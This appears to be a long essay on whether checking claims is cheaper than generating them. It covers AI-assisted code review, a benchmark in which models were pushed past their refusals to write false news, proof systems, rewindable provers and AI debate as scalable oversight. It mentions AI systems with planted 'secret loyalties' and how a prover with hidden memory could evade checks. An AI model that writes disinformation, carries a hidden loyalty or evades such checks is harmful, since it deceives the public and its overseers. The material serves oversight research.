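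People reviewed more changes than before, but the company relied mainly on AI tools to keep up. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People approved about half of all changes without comment in both periods, but the share on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after, so the additional reviews were approvals without comment.

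Yet the share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that the measure misses undiscovered defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. It would also miss anything that somebody hid on purpose, since developers undo only the changes they find a problem with. The data also come from a single company with unlimited AI budgets and unusual enthusiasm for the tools.

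*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 changes per quarter to open-source software for AI research. Its evidence is mixed on whether reviewers neglect AI-written code in particular. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than others, typically by about 8 percentage points, but the difference disappears after weighting by contributor. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of change, including code with no sign of AI use.

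Internal company review is also one of the few points where an employee might notice that a system has a secret loyalty. An engineer who approves a change without reading it can't later tell a reporter what it contained.

### Documents

Much of a reporter's checking resembles office work, such as pulling figures out of contracts or matching names against a list. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much of an AI tool's output a person must still review in six similar tasks from financial services. When the tool gave only its answers, the reviewer had to check all of them, because nothing indicated which ones were doubtful. When it also had to cite its source and state its confidence, the reviewer could skip the confident answers and check 49%. The remaining errors stayed below 1% in 17 of 20 test configurations. A further round in which the tool checked itself reduced the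 share to 44%, but it took about twice as long and errors exceeded 1% more often.

The saving depended on the task. For summaries of real investment fund documents, the confidence ratings were barely better than chance at separating right from wrong. Ahuja is an independent researcher who used a small sample, and most of his documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones. The larger problem for someone checking the powerful is that the method relies on the tool to give low confidence ratings when it is uncertain. That is reasonable for a tool the reporter runs herself, but a ministry that plants a false figure in a report will state it with complete confidence.

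### VEX-Bench and the price of a false article

News claims can rarely be checked mechanically. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of writing a false news article with AI with the cost of checking one. They chose 60 topics from real news coverage in six areas, including health, politics and finance. For each topic, the models either invented an article or rewrote a true one so that it misled. They tested seven models with seven methods, for 5,880 attempts in all. The methods were a plain request and six published techniques (DisinfoCap, ISC, JailNewsBench, MisinfoQA, PoisonedRAG and PAP), some of which get round a model's refusals.

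A language model then rated each article on how specific its claims were, how much harm they could do, how authoritative its sources seemed, how much it looked like real journalism, and how hard it would be to check. Two people rated a sample of 100 articles to test whether the model's ratings were sensible, and agreement was moderate to good. Separately, an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to check each article with web searches. The average costs in US cents per article were:

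| Model that wrote the article | Writing | Checking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.11 | 16.61 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.07 | 16.76 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169.0 |
| All articles | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

The ratios above 100 come almost entirely from the two models that were cheapest to write with. Checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model wrote the article, while writing costs varied more than thirtyfold. The method mattered less, with average ratios from 8.1 for ISC to 21.9 for a plain request. The costs cover only attempts that produced a usable article. Models refused plain requests more often than not, so a usable article from a plain request costs somewhat more than the table shows,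 but nearly every attempt with ISC succeeded.

Web searches, at an assumed price of 2.5 cents each, made up about two-thirds of the checking cost. The rest was the cost of running the model that read the results and reasoned about them. Without the searches, the overall ratio would fall from 12.4 to about 4.4. So most of the cost of what Huang and colleagues call verification comes from searching for evidence that nobody supplied, and that cost depends on what a search company charges.

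Their figures probably understate the cost of settling a claim. The articles often attributed invented statements to nonexistent experts at real institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve. The agent could not resolve some of these claims because doing so required a specialist or records that aren't public. A fact-checker would have to telephone the institution, which costs far more than 18 cents.

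Eighteen cents is still affordable at moderate volumes. If a propaganda office published 10,000 articles a day with the cheapest model, it would spend about $13 and the checkers about $2,160, which a large news organisation could pay. It could not pay to check a million articles a day, which would cost the propaganda office $1,300 and the checkers $216,000.

### Verification pressure

When claims arrive in bulk, the total matters more than the cost of a single check. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, express this as a ratio that they call verification pressure. They developed it for scientific papers, but it applies to any stream of claims:

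pressure = (claims per day × cost per claim) ÷ checking capacity per day

The checkers can cover every claim if the pressure is 1 or less. Above 1, the share they can check is 1 divided by the pressure.

Suppose a government and its supporters put out 10,000 claims a day and a fact-checker needs 20 minutes for each. Checking them all would take about 3,333 hours. If the country has 100 fact-checkers who each work eight hours a day, they have 800 hours, so the pressure (hours needed divided by hours available) is about 4.2. They can check about 24% of the claims, and the rest go out unchecked.

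You and colleagues also account for inconclusive checks by dividing the time a check takes by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how decisive its evidence is. If the 20-minute check is only half decisive, its effective time is 40 minutes, the pressure doubles to 8.3, and the share falls to 12%. This is why spending months checking a mathematical proof can be a smaller burden than doing a quick check that leaves the claim in dispute.

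AI can help the checkers too. If it cut the time per claim from 20 minutes to 5, the pressure in the example would drop to about 1.04 and the staff could check 96% of the claims. But the government could raise the pressure back to 4.2 by publishing four times as much. At the price of the cheapest model in VEX-Bench, the extra 30,000 articles would cost about $39 a day.

The model also describes how scarce checking affects the people who make claims. An author puts a share e of her effort into getting things right and the remaining 1 − e into making them look right. Getting things right brings a benefit f(e), which grows more slowly as e rises. Looking right helps only when nobody checks, so its expected benefit is (1 − q) × γ × (1 − e), where q is the share of claims that get checked and γ is the benefit per unit of effort put into looking right when nobody checks. The author does best when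 a little more effort would bring the same benefit in either use, which is where f′(e) = (1 − q)γ.

For example, suppose f(e) = e − e²/2, so that f′(e) = 1 − e, and γ = 1. If every claim is checked, the author puts all her effort into being right. If 24% are checked, she puts in 24% of her effort. If AI writing tools then raise γ to 1.4, (1 − q)γ exceeds 1 and her honest effort drops to zero, even though 24% of claims are still checked. These numbers are invented, and You and colleagues report no measurements, but a drop in honest effort is plausible in a statistics office or a press department as well as in science. A surge in claims could then lower the quality of statements from officials who never meant to deceive anyone.

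The 24% figure assumes that checkers pick claims at random, but they don't. A newspaper that concentrates on the minister's most important claims may get most of the benefit by checking a small share of them. However, Huang and colleagues point out that editors pick articles with authoritative sources and alarming claims for checking. Somebody who wants to waste a newsroom's time can write articles with those features.

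### Passing a partial check

A checker who can't test every claim in a long document often tests a few and judges the whole by those. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) shows that passing such a test can be weak evidence that a document is reliable. In the paper's model, a document is either reliable, with no false claims, or unreliable, with a certain number of them. The checker tests a few claims at random and passes the document if all of them hold up. The predictive value of a pass is the probability that a document that passed is reliable.

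Suppose a document makes 10 claims, either all true or 2 of them false, and a checker tests 5 at random. If 2 are false, the document passes only when both are among the 5 she doesn't test, which has a probability of 5/10 × 4/9, or about 22%. If she initially thought the two cases equally likely, a pass raises her confidence that all the claims are true from 50% to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.22), or about 82%.

Now the author adds 70 true claims, and the checker still has time to test only 5. She misses both false claims with probability 75/80 × 74/79, or about 88%, so a pass raises her confidence from 50% to only 53%. The document is now more likely to pass, but a pass is almost no evidence that it is free of false claims, although the author removed none. To get back to 80% confidence she would have to test 40 of the 80 claims, and for 90% she would need to test 53. For long documents with few errors,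 the number of checks needed grows roughly in proportion to the length.

Bańka and Chudziak confirmed the formula in simulations, using documents assembled from claims that other researchers had already labelled as supported or not. The simulations test the arithmetic but not real checking, because the checker never misjudges a claim and all claims matter equally. The result also depends heavily on how reliable the source is assumed to be at the start. If only 20% of a ministry's reports are reliable, and 5 of a report's 80 claims are checked and pass, the probability that the report is reliable rises to only about 22%.

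A government could use this padding deliberately, and the rewritten articles in VEX-Bench resemble this tactic. After some methods of rewriting, the checking agent still found support for about 80% of the claims, compared with about 96% in the originals.

By the same arithmetic, someone who only wants to expose the ministry has better odds. A reporter who tests 5 of a report's 80 claims has about a 12% chance of catching at least one of the two false ones. If the ministry publishes twenty such reports and she tests 5 claims in each, her chance of catching at least one falsehood rises to about 93%.

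### Why the gap changes direction

Whether checking is easier than generating depends partly on what the generator has to achieve. A solver of Rivin's problems needs the correct answer, which is rare and hard to find. Someone writing a false article needs only plausible text, which a language model can produce for a fraction of a cent. The familiar claim that checking is easier compares checking with finding the truth, which a liar doesn't have to do. Reporting a true article on one of the VEX-Bench topics would also have required searches and phone calls, but Huang and colleagues did not measure that cost. An honest government has to do this work, so the checker's disadvantage is greatest when the claims are false.

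The effort of checking a claim also depends on who supplies the evidence. A Lean file contains everything the kernel needs, whereas the agent in VEX-Bench had to search the web for evidence. This can vary even for the same claim. A checker can look up who owns a firm if there is a public register of owners, but otherwise has to find the evidence elsewhere.

A test that takes little effort to run also has to withstand an opponent who can try many times. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, argue that sound tests with both properties exist only in formal settings, such as proof kernels, running programs and the rules of games. In their small experiment, a computer generated many candidate programs and a judge picked the best. One judge ran the programs, and its choice from 2,048 candidates gave the right output in 83% of test cases. Another judge was a simple statistical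 model that used only information about which instructions a program contained. Its choices improved up to about 512 candidates and then got worse. From 2,048 candidates, it picked programs that were right only 10% of the time, compared with 8% for a random pick.

The experiment used a deliberately crude statistical judge, and in a larger version the quality of its choices levelled off instead of collapsing. A strong language model also held up better as a judge than a weak one. Even so, a ministry that knows how an automatic test scores its tenders can exploit the same weakness. More compute makes this easier, but it cannot get a false theorem past a sound proof-checking kernel.

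The same argument can take more or less work to check, depending on the form of the document. Ma (2026) points out in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that a scientific paper compresses a network of claims, evidence and assumptions into continuous prose, so every reader who wants to check it has to rebuild the network. Ma proposes that authors also publish the network itself, with each claim linked to its support, so that readers can examine one piece at a time. This takes authors some work. Outside mathematics, it makes errors easier to spot but does not rule them out.

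A ministry that chooses the form of its own documents therefore also chooses how much work its critics must do. If a law required it to publish every tender in a standard format, with separate fields for the scores, the reasons and the owners of each bidder, the reporter could compare all the awards with a short program instead of reading thousands of pages. The ministry could still enter false data, but it would have to make specific statements that somebody could later prove wrong.

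## Proofs that let a weak verifier check a long computation

A ministry that publishes its tenders in a standard format saves its critics a lot of reading, and it could save them more work by doing some extra calculation. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have designed proof systems for this purpose. A strong party, the prover, claims that a long computation has a certain result. A weak party, the verifier, decides whether to accept the claim with far less work than the computation took, and without having to trust the prover. The prover, who has the computing power, does nearly all the work, as the argument from easy checking requires.

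### Random questions

In an interactive proof, the verifier asks random questions, and after each answer the prover must prove a new claim. Many of these systems use the sum-check protocol, which works this way.

Suppose a ministry lets a firm bid if it has a local depot or ten years of experience. Let x be 1 if the firm has a depot and 0 if not, and define y the same way for experience. The formula x + y − xy equals 1 for firms that may bid and 0 for the rest. Three of the four combinations of x and y allow a bid, so the formula's values over all four add up to 3. Anyone can do this sum, but thirty criteria would give more than a billion combinations.

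An honest ministry can convince a verifier that the total is 3 as follows:

1. The ministry adds up the formula over both values of y, leaves x open, and sends the result, x + 1. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5, which turns x + 1 into 6. The ministry now has to show that the formula with x = 5 adds up to 6 over the two values of y.
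3. The ministry sends the formula with x = 5, which simplifies to 5 − 4y. The verifier puts in y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 5 + 1 = 6.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 3, and gets −7. She then puts x = 5 and y = 3 into the original formula herself, gets 5 + 3 − 15 = −7, and accepts.

Now suppose the ministry wants to seem more open than it is, so it claims that all four kinds of firm may bid. The correct polynomial, x + 1, would give a total of 3, so the ministry sends 2x + 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4. The verifier picks x = 5 again, and the ministry has to defend a total of 11 when the true total is 6. It sends 5 + y, which gives 5 + 6 = 11. The verifier then checks y = 3, where 5 + y is 8 but the original formula gives −7, so she rejects the claim.

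The ministry's lie goes undetected only if a random number falls where a false line crosses the true one. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the verifier picks from 101 numbers, the chance is at most 1 in 101 per round. More complicated rules produce curves that can cross a few more times, but real systems pick from so many numbers that the chance is still negligible. Each extra criterion doubles the number of combinations but adds only one round. With thirty criteria, the ministry must go through about a billion combinations, while the verifier needs thirty short rounds and one evaluation of the formula.

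The same method can show that a total is zero, for example that no firm could meet the criteria. Claims of this kind usually have no known short certificate, but a verifier who can ask questions can check them without one.

### What the theorems guarantee

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) summarises the main results. The most famous is IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir proved with a more elaborate version of the method above. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. These are exactly the problems in IP, whose answers a polynomial-time verifier can check by questioning a prover. The protection against lies holds however much compute the prover has, so building more data centres doesn't help a ministry deceive the verifier. But an honest prover may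 also need exponential time, which is impractical for any ministry.

By the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), anyone with a certificate for an NP problem can rewrite it in a longer form that a verifier can test by reading only three randomly chosen bits. The rewriting spreads every error across the whole text, so a false proof fails the test with a fixed probability regardless of its length. The verifier repeats the test until she is satisfied.

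In doubly-efficient proofs, even the honest prover needs only polynomial time. A well-known version comes from Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum. According to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), the verifier's work in this version grows with the length of the input and the number of steps that must run one after another, while steps that can run in parallel add very little. A computer can calculate the entries of a matrix product in parallel, so this kind of proof suits AI models fairly well.

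The PCP theorem assumes that the prover can't alter the text once the verifier starts reading. If the ministry keeps the text on its own computers, it could invent each bit on request. Succinct arguments solve this with a hash tree, which condenses the text into a short fingerprint. The ministry sends the fingerprint first, then reveals the requested bits along with data showing that they belong to the text with that fingerprint. The verifier reads very little, but the protection is weaker because a prover with enough compute could find two texts with the same fingerprint. Nobody has proven that this is as hard as cryptographers believe. These schemes are called "arguments" because a "proof" must hold even against a prover with unlimited compute.

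### What the prover pays

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, timed Flock, one of the fastest current proof systems, on BLAKE3, a function that calculates fingerprints of files. On one processor core, Flock took 19.8 seconds to prove about a million steps of BLAKE3, which cover about 67 megabytes of data. An ordinary program processes that much data in well under a second, so proving took at least twenty times as long as computing. A company can easily pay for that in one disputed decision. But if it spends a billion dollars a year running its models, proving everything at that rate would cost at least twenty billion, so somebody has to choose which decisions need a proof.

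Part of this overhead guards against a prover that uses its own compute to cheat. Most deployed succinct arguments need no conversation, because the prover derives the verifier's "random" questions from the fingerprint of its own text. Anyone can check the finished argument later, but a dishonest prover can also retry in private until it gets questions it can answer. Flock therefore makes cheating take about 2¹²⁸ attempts by default, which is out of reach for everyone. When a live verifier asks the questions, each failed attempt is visible, and Guan and colleagues consider a chance of about one in a trillion (2⁻⁴⁰) that cheating succeeds low enough. That chance would be too high if attempts were private, because a ministry with a large data centre could easily make a trillion of them.

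The cryptography could also fail. Guan and colleagues cite a preprint from October 2026 with a much faster attack on elliptic curves, which many succinct arguments use. The attack depends on the unreviewed results against the exponential time hypothesis. It would not break arguments that use only hash functions.

### Proving that a published rule made a decision

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to decide on loans. It publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights and has to use that model for every applicant. When it refuses an applicant, it sends her a succinct argument that the model with this fingerprint, given the data in her application, produces a refusal. Her computer or a newspaper's can check the argument quickly.

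A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a claim is true and gives her no other information about the data behind it, so the bank can keep the weights private, which it couldn't do with Freivalds' test. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) lists systems that do this for large language models. It also mentions ZkAudit, which checks computations on private models and training data, and OATH, which certifies that a private model meets a fairness standard.

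Such proofs would make one kind of selective law enforcement harder, in which a leader has the tax office run a harsher model on his opponents. If every tax decision needed a proof that it came from the model with one published fingerprint, the harsher model's decisions would fail the check. The leader would have to abuse a step the proof doesn't cover, for instance by choosing by hand whom to audit.

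The proof shows that the computation was done correctly, not that its inputs are true. If an official records that a firm has no depot when it has one, the ministry can still validly prove that the rule excludes the firm. A company can also prove that it ran a model correctly even if the model has a secret loyalty. Signed inputs would partly solve the first problem. If the land registry signs its entry for the depot, the proof can include a check of the signature, and then an official at the ministry can't falsify the entry alone.

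### When a computation depends on judgement

Few official decisions follow a formula such as x + y − xy. The tender might require a "suitable" firm, and a person has to judge who is suitable. Computer scientists call such a source of answers an oracle, which a computation can question but can't look inside. A database that the checker can query but not copy is also an oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of laws and contracts, where only human judgement can settle what a passage means and a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

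Researchers showed in 1994 that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem can fail when computations have access to an oracle. A proof system relativizes if it works with any oracle, and the classical ones don't. The example of the bidding rule suggests why. In the last step, the verifier put x = 5 and y = 3 into the formula. No firm has a depot value of 5, but the formula still has a value there, and the verifier caught the lie at that point. An official acting as the oracle can say whether a firm with a depot and no experience is suitable, but she has no answer for x = 5 and y = 3.

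In 2025 Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no proof system can be both efficient for the verifier and valid for every computation with an oracle. Chiesa and colleagues explain that this holds even if the verifier can ask the prover questions and the prover has limited compute. Chen and colleagues give the intuition. Suppose a computation checks a million records and outputs "clean" only if every one is harmless. If the prover lies about one record, the others don't reveal the lie, and a verifier who checks half of them misses it half the time. To catch it reliably she has to check nearly all of them, which saves her almost no work.

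This result rules out a single method for all cases, so researchers have looked for restrictions that make efficient proofs possible. Debate assumes that one of two competing provers is honest, but Chen and colleagues do without that assumption in two settings. In one, the verifier needs to ask the oracle only one question, provided the oracle behaves like a simple formula that also has values at points outside the original data, such as x = 5. A standard method can extend any database into such a formula, but the value at a random point depends on every entry, so whoever answers the question has to read the whole database. An independent register office could do this for the public, but a reporter who gets a few files at a time could not.

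### Computations that tolerate some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues' other setting requires the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. They consider this requirement natural for human judgement, because people make mistakes, and a result that a few mistakes could reverse wouldn't mean much.

Say a panel of experts could judge each of 40,000 contract awards as fair or unfair, and the ministry claims that they would find most awards fair. In truth they would approve only 8,000. To support its claim, the ministry needs a list with more than 20,000 favourable judgements, so over 12,000 of them, or 30% of the list, must be false. The ministry and the verifier proceed as follows:

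1. The ministry writes down all 40,000 questions and answers and sends the fingerprint of the list.
2. It gives a succinct argument that it has a list with this fingerprint and that the list leads to the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks some entries at random, and the ministry reveals them.
4. She puts those questions to the experts herself and compares the answers.

Checking about 1/ε entries is enough, because a false result requires more than a fraction ε of the answers to be false. Here, checking ten entries would miss the lie less than 3% of the time, and the number of entries needed doesn't grow with the length of the list. As with Freivalds' random list, the ministry must not know her picks in advance, so it has to send the fingerprint first.

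Chen and colleagues also have a version that holds against a prover with unlimited compute, which makes it safer against a government, but it takes the verifier more work. Ignoring smaller factors, she asks the experts about 1/ε questions, and the time she spends on the conversation grows with ε times the number of answers. She can choose a smaller ε to balance the two, because a computation that is robust for a large ε is also robust for a smaller one. For a million answers, she would ask about a thousand questions, where the version with fingerprints might need ten. The number also grows when later questions depend on earlier answers, as they do in most investigations.

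The robustness requirement excludes many of the claims that matter most for limiting power. "Most contracts were fair" can be robust, but a single record can make "No secret order was given" false, so the tolerated fraction is practically zero and the verifier has to check everything. Similarly, one instruction in training could give an AI system a secret loyalty. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes but hardly against a targeted lie. If five experts judge each of 40,000 records, the ministry reports 200,000 answers and can hide one order by falsifying just three of them.

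A robust claim can also be true but irrelevant. A minister who steers the hundred largest contracts to his friends can prove that more than 99% of all awards were fair. The reporter does better if she can choose the claim, for example by asking what share of the money went to fair awards. But in these systems the prover usually proposes the claim, and power-holders will propose claims they can prove.

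### Provers that the verifier can rewind

Guan and colleagues found a way to avoid fingerprints. Someone who controls the machine on which an AI system runs can save its state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask something else. The system then doesn't remember the earlier question, so it can't adapt its new answer to fit an earlier lie. The verifier is effectively reading from a fixed text, as the PCP theorem requires. These rewindable proofs work even against provers with unlimited compute and use no cryptography. The computation must still be robust, and unless its description is short, the verifier must first read that description once.

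For their test, Guan and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise a handwritten digit from six visible pixels, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. They treated it as the oracle. The computation shows it many random sets of six pixels from one image and reports whether most of its guesses agree with a given digit. They ran this on 50 images with between 2⁸ and 2²⁶ guesses per image. The typical (median) costs were:

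| Guesses in the computation | Guesses the verifier checked | Time to run the computation | Verifier's time, as a multiple | Prover's time, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 14.9 microseconds | 46.2 | 117 |
| 4,194,304 | 76 | 0.95 milliseconds | 1.17 | 60.9 |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 | 58.8 |

The verifier checked about 76 guesses at every computation size, 840,000 times fewer than the largest computation used. But for computations with fewer than about seven million guesses, verifying took longer than running them. This comparison is unfair to the proof system because the researchers had calculated all the guesses in advance, so looking one up took almost no time. If each guess came from a large AI model or a human expert, getting those 76 would matter far more than the rest of the verifier's work.

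The experiment gives little evidence about harder cases. Guan and colleagues picked images that met their standard of robustness, and they point out that for a plain majority the verifier doesn't need a prover, because she could sample about 76 guesses herself and see which digit leads. A prover becomes useful when the computation does something more complicated with the answers or uses them to decide what to ask next, and they didn't test such computations. They also assumed that saving and restoring take no compute, although each restoration of a real model means copying its state.

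They stress that the guarantee holds only if the prover has no storage outside the part that the verifier rewinds. Otherwise, the prover could save a note about the first question and read it while answering the second. An outside checker almost never has this kind of control over a power-holder's system. A reporter who sends questions to a ministry's data centre can't know whether the machine really returned to an earlier state, or whether a second copy recorded her questions. Rewinding also works only on computers, because a human official would remember the first question while answering the second.

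A regulator or a court might be able to run a copy of the ministry's system on its own machines, if it had the power to demand one. Guan and colleagues also mention trusted hardware, which means chips designed so that even their owner can't interfere with certain operations. A checker who relies on these chips has to trust the manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine.

The reporter does have full control over an open-weight model on her own computer. She could use a rewindable proof to check that it had summed up a huge collection of records correctly, even if she suspected errors or a hidden bias. But she would then have to run the prover as well as the verifier, and in the largest test the prover took almost 60 times as long as the computation itself. Proof systems were attractive because they left that work to the power-holder.

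### Checking evidence that stays secret

Governments often refuse to show evidence because it is secret. For ordinary computations, zero-knowledge proofs largely remove this excuse. A security service could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its list of payments, then prove, without revealing any of them, that they add up to its published budget and that none went to firms publicly listed as linked to the minister's relatives. The service could still have entered a false payee, because such proofs don't establish that their inputs are true, but it couldn't claim that the check would endanger its agents.

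Suppose instead that the service makes a claim that depends on judgement, such as that a secret surveillance file meets the legal standard and that any qualified judge would agree. Chiesa and colleagues proved that, in general, a verifier can't check claims like this without learning what is in the file, even if she spends far more time than the computation takes. The same is true if two AI systems debate the question in front of her.

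The proof uses a table of random yes-or-no answers, with a row for each possible file and a column for each question to the judge. The service claims to have a file for which every answer is yes. With m questions and 2ᵐ possible files, there is about a 37% chance that no such file exists. In that case, a dishonest service can pick a row at random, pretend that all its answers are yes, and otherwise do exactly what an honest one would do. A verifier who never asks the judge about that row sees the same messages and answers as she would if the claim were true. To catch the lie, she would have to know which file the row stands for, and the service keeps that secret.

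This describes a real difficulty with official secrecy, although a judge's answers aren't random and particular cases may be easier. To confirm a legal judgement independently, a citizen has to show the file to a judge she chooses, and if she can do that, the file is no longer secret from her.

Chiesa and colleagues also found a way round the problem by having the oracle sign its answers. The judge reads the file and digitally signs each question and answer. The service then proves in zero knowledge that it has a file and a set of answers with valid signatures, and that the answers together meet the legal standard. The verifier needs only the judge's public key and does little work. She doesn't see the file, the questions or the answers. The method requires only a standard assumption about hash functions, and it works for every computation whose oracle signs its answers.

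This adds little when one judge gives a single yes or no, since she could publish her verdict. It becomes useful when a claim combines many secret judgements. For example, the service could prove that judges approved all 300 of its surveillance files and that no file concerned a member of parliament.

Signatures also remove the need for robustness. If an archive signs each of its 40,000 records, the ministry can prove that none of them contains an illegal order, and the verifier doesn't have to read any of them. The ministry does the extra computation.

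In exchange, everyone has to trust the signer. Chiesa and colleagues assume that the signer sees all the questions, signs only genuine answers and keeps the signing key private. Secret courts and cleared inspectors already do similar work, and how far their signatures can be trusted depends on how independent they are. If the minister appoints the judge, the judge could sign false answers and the proof would still pass verification.

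A signature also can't cover something the signer never saw, such as an order given by telephone. The archive can number the records it does hold and sign the latest number, so that the ministry can't leave one out of its proof.

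## Debate between two AI systems before a weak judge

In the proof systems above, the power-holder argues its case alone. If the case depends on judgement, the verifier needs extra conditions, such as a robust computation or a trusted signer, to catch a lie. In debate, an opponent has the job of catching lies. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. In this zero-sum game, two systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information.

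Both sides may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where it holds. A reporter who accuses a ministry could use the same game, with a citizen or a court as the judge. Each side would then run its own AI system, and the ministry's might have far more compute.

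### One contract award, move by move

Suppose a ministry's published rule gives a road contract to the firm with the highest total over 64 scored items, each worth up to ten points. The ministry gave 431 points to Alder, a firm owned by a friend of the minister, and 425 to its rival Birch. A reporter's AI system rescored Birch's bid and got 433. The judge is a citizen who has only an hour and can't score 64 items herself. So the ministry has to split Birch's total into two subtotals, the reporter disputes one, and the ministry splits that one again.

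| Round | Items in dispute | Ministry's subtotals for Birch | Reporter disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–64 | 210 for items 1–32, 215 for 33–64 | 1–32 |
| 2 | 1–32 | 108 for items 1–16, 102 for 17–32 | 17–32 |
| 3 | 17–32 | 49 for items 17–24, 53 for 25–32 | 17–24 |
| 4 | 17–24 | 27 for items 17–20, 22 for 21–24 | 21–24 |
| 5 | 21–24 | 15 for items 21–22, 7 for 23–24 | 23–24 |
| 6 | 23–24 | 0 for item 23, 7 for item 24 | 23 |

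Item 23 gives eight points to any firm with a depot within 20 kilometres of the site. The ministry says Birch's depot is too far away. The reporter points to the address in Birch's bid, and the judge measures 14 kilometres on a map. The ministry loses after the judge has done six additions and measured one distance.

If the figure the ministry is defending is false, at least one of its two subtotals must also be false, because they must add up to that figure. If the ministry had told the truth, the reporter would have ended up disputing a correct score and lost.

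Irving and colleagues want one proven flaw to decide the debate, even if the losing side also made several good points. They admit that judges may find this unnatural, because speakers in most human debates lose credit for leaving an argument unanswered. Under that rule, the debaters would have to address every argument, and the debate could not stay short.

This debate settles whether the ministry followed its own rule, but not whether it wrote the rule to suit Alder, which is the abuse in the road contracts case. The reporter would have to raise that as a separate question, and that question has no total to split into parts.

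### Long computations and short debates

Six rounds were enough for 64 items, and forty would be enough for a trillion. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below some huge number. One debater states the count for the whole range and for half of it, and the other picks the half whose count is wrong. They repeat this on the chosen half until a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

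"AI Safety via Debate" uses complexity classes to describe which problems debate can settle. A polynomial-time judge working alone can settle the problems in P, and if one debater may show her a certificate, she can settle those in NP. If an opponent may reply, the question becomes whether there is a statement that no reply can defeat, and each further round adds another "there is a statement such that for every reply". When the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE.

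The same halving explains this. A computation with limited memory can run for an exponential number of steps, but its state at any moment is short enough to write down. One debater writes down the state halfway through, the other says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. Conversely, a computer with polynomial memory can work out who would win a debate by trying every possible exchange one after another and reusing the same memory.

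A single prover can also handle every problem in PSPACE, but its methods can fail when steps depend on an oracle. Halving doesn't depend on what happens inside each step, so it still works when a step consists of asking an expert. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, because it assumes debaters with unlimited compute and a judge who never makes a mistake.

### What the judge has to read

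In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measured the judge's work by the number of bits she has to read. In their version, one debater writes down the result of every elementary step, or gate, of a computation. The opponent names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, its output and its two inputs. For a computation with a billion gates, she reads about 33 bits, with 30 for the gate's number and one for each of the three values.

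No other debate rules could let the judge read much less. If each bit she reads determines where she looks next, reading 20 bits lets her reach only about a million different places. She therefore has to read about 20 bits to check a claim that depends on all of a million bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that picking places at random would save her only a few bits.

In the contract debate, the last of these bits corresponded to looking up an address. For a law or a contract, it might instead correspond to deciding what an ambiguous clause means, which takes longer and can go wrong. The result also assumes both debaters have unlimited compute, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge's work stays this small when the debaters' compute is limited.

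### What the honest side has to compute

The reporter won because she knew in every round which half contained the error. To know that, she had to score all 64 items of Birch's bid, unless somebody had told her where the error was. The ministry should have done the same work. In the 2018 version of debate, an honest debater might have to carry out an exponentially long computation.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate, called doubly-efficient debate, that limits how much computation the honest debater needs. If a computation takes T steps, some of which consult an oracle such as human judgement, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, even against a liar with unlimited compute. If T is a billion, that is about 30 billion steps, ignoring constant factors. The judge asks the oracle a constant number of questions, however large T is.

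Even a thousand times more compute wouldn't help a lying ministry here, because the rules and the data are fixed. The honest debater runs the computation and compares her version with the ministry's, line by line. At the first line where they differ, everything that line depends on is correct, so the ministry's line must be wrong. She points to that line, and the judge checks it.

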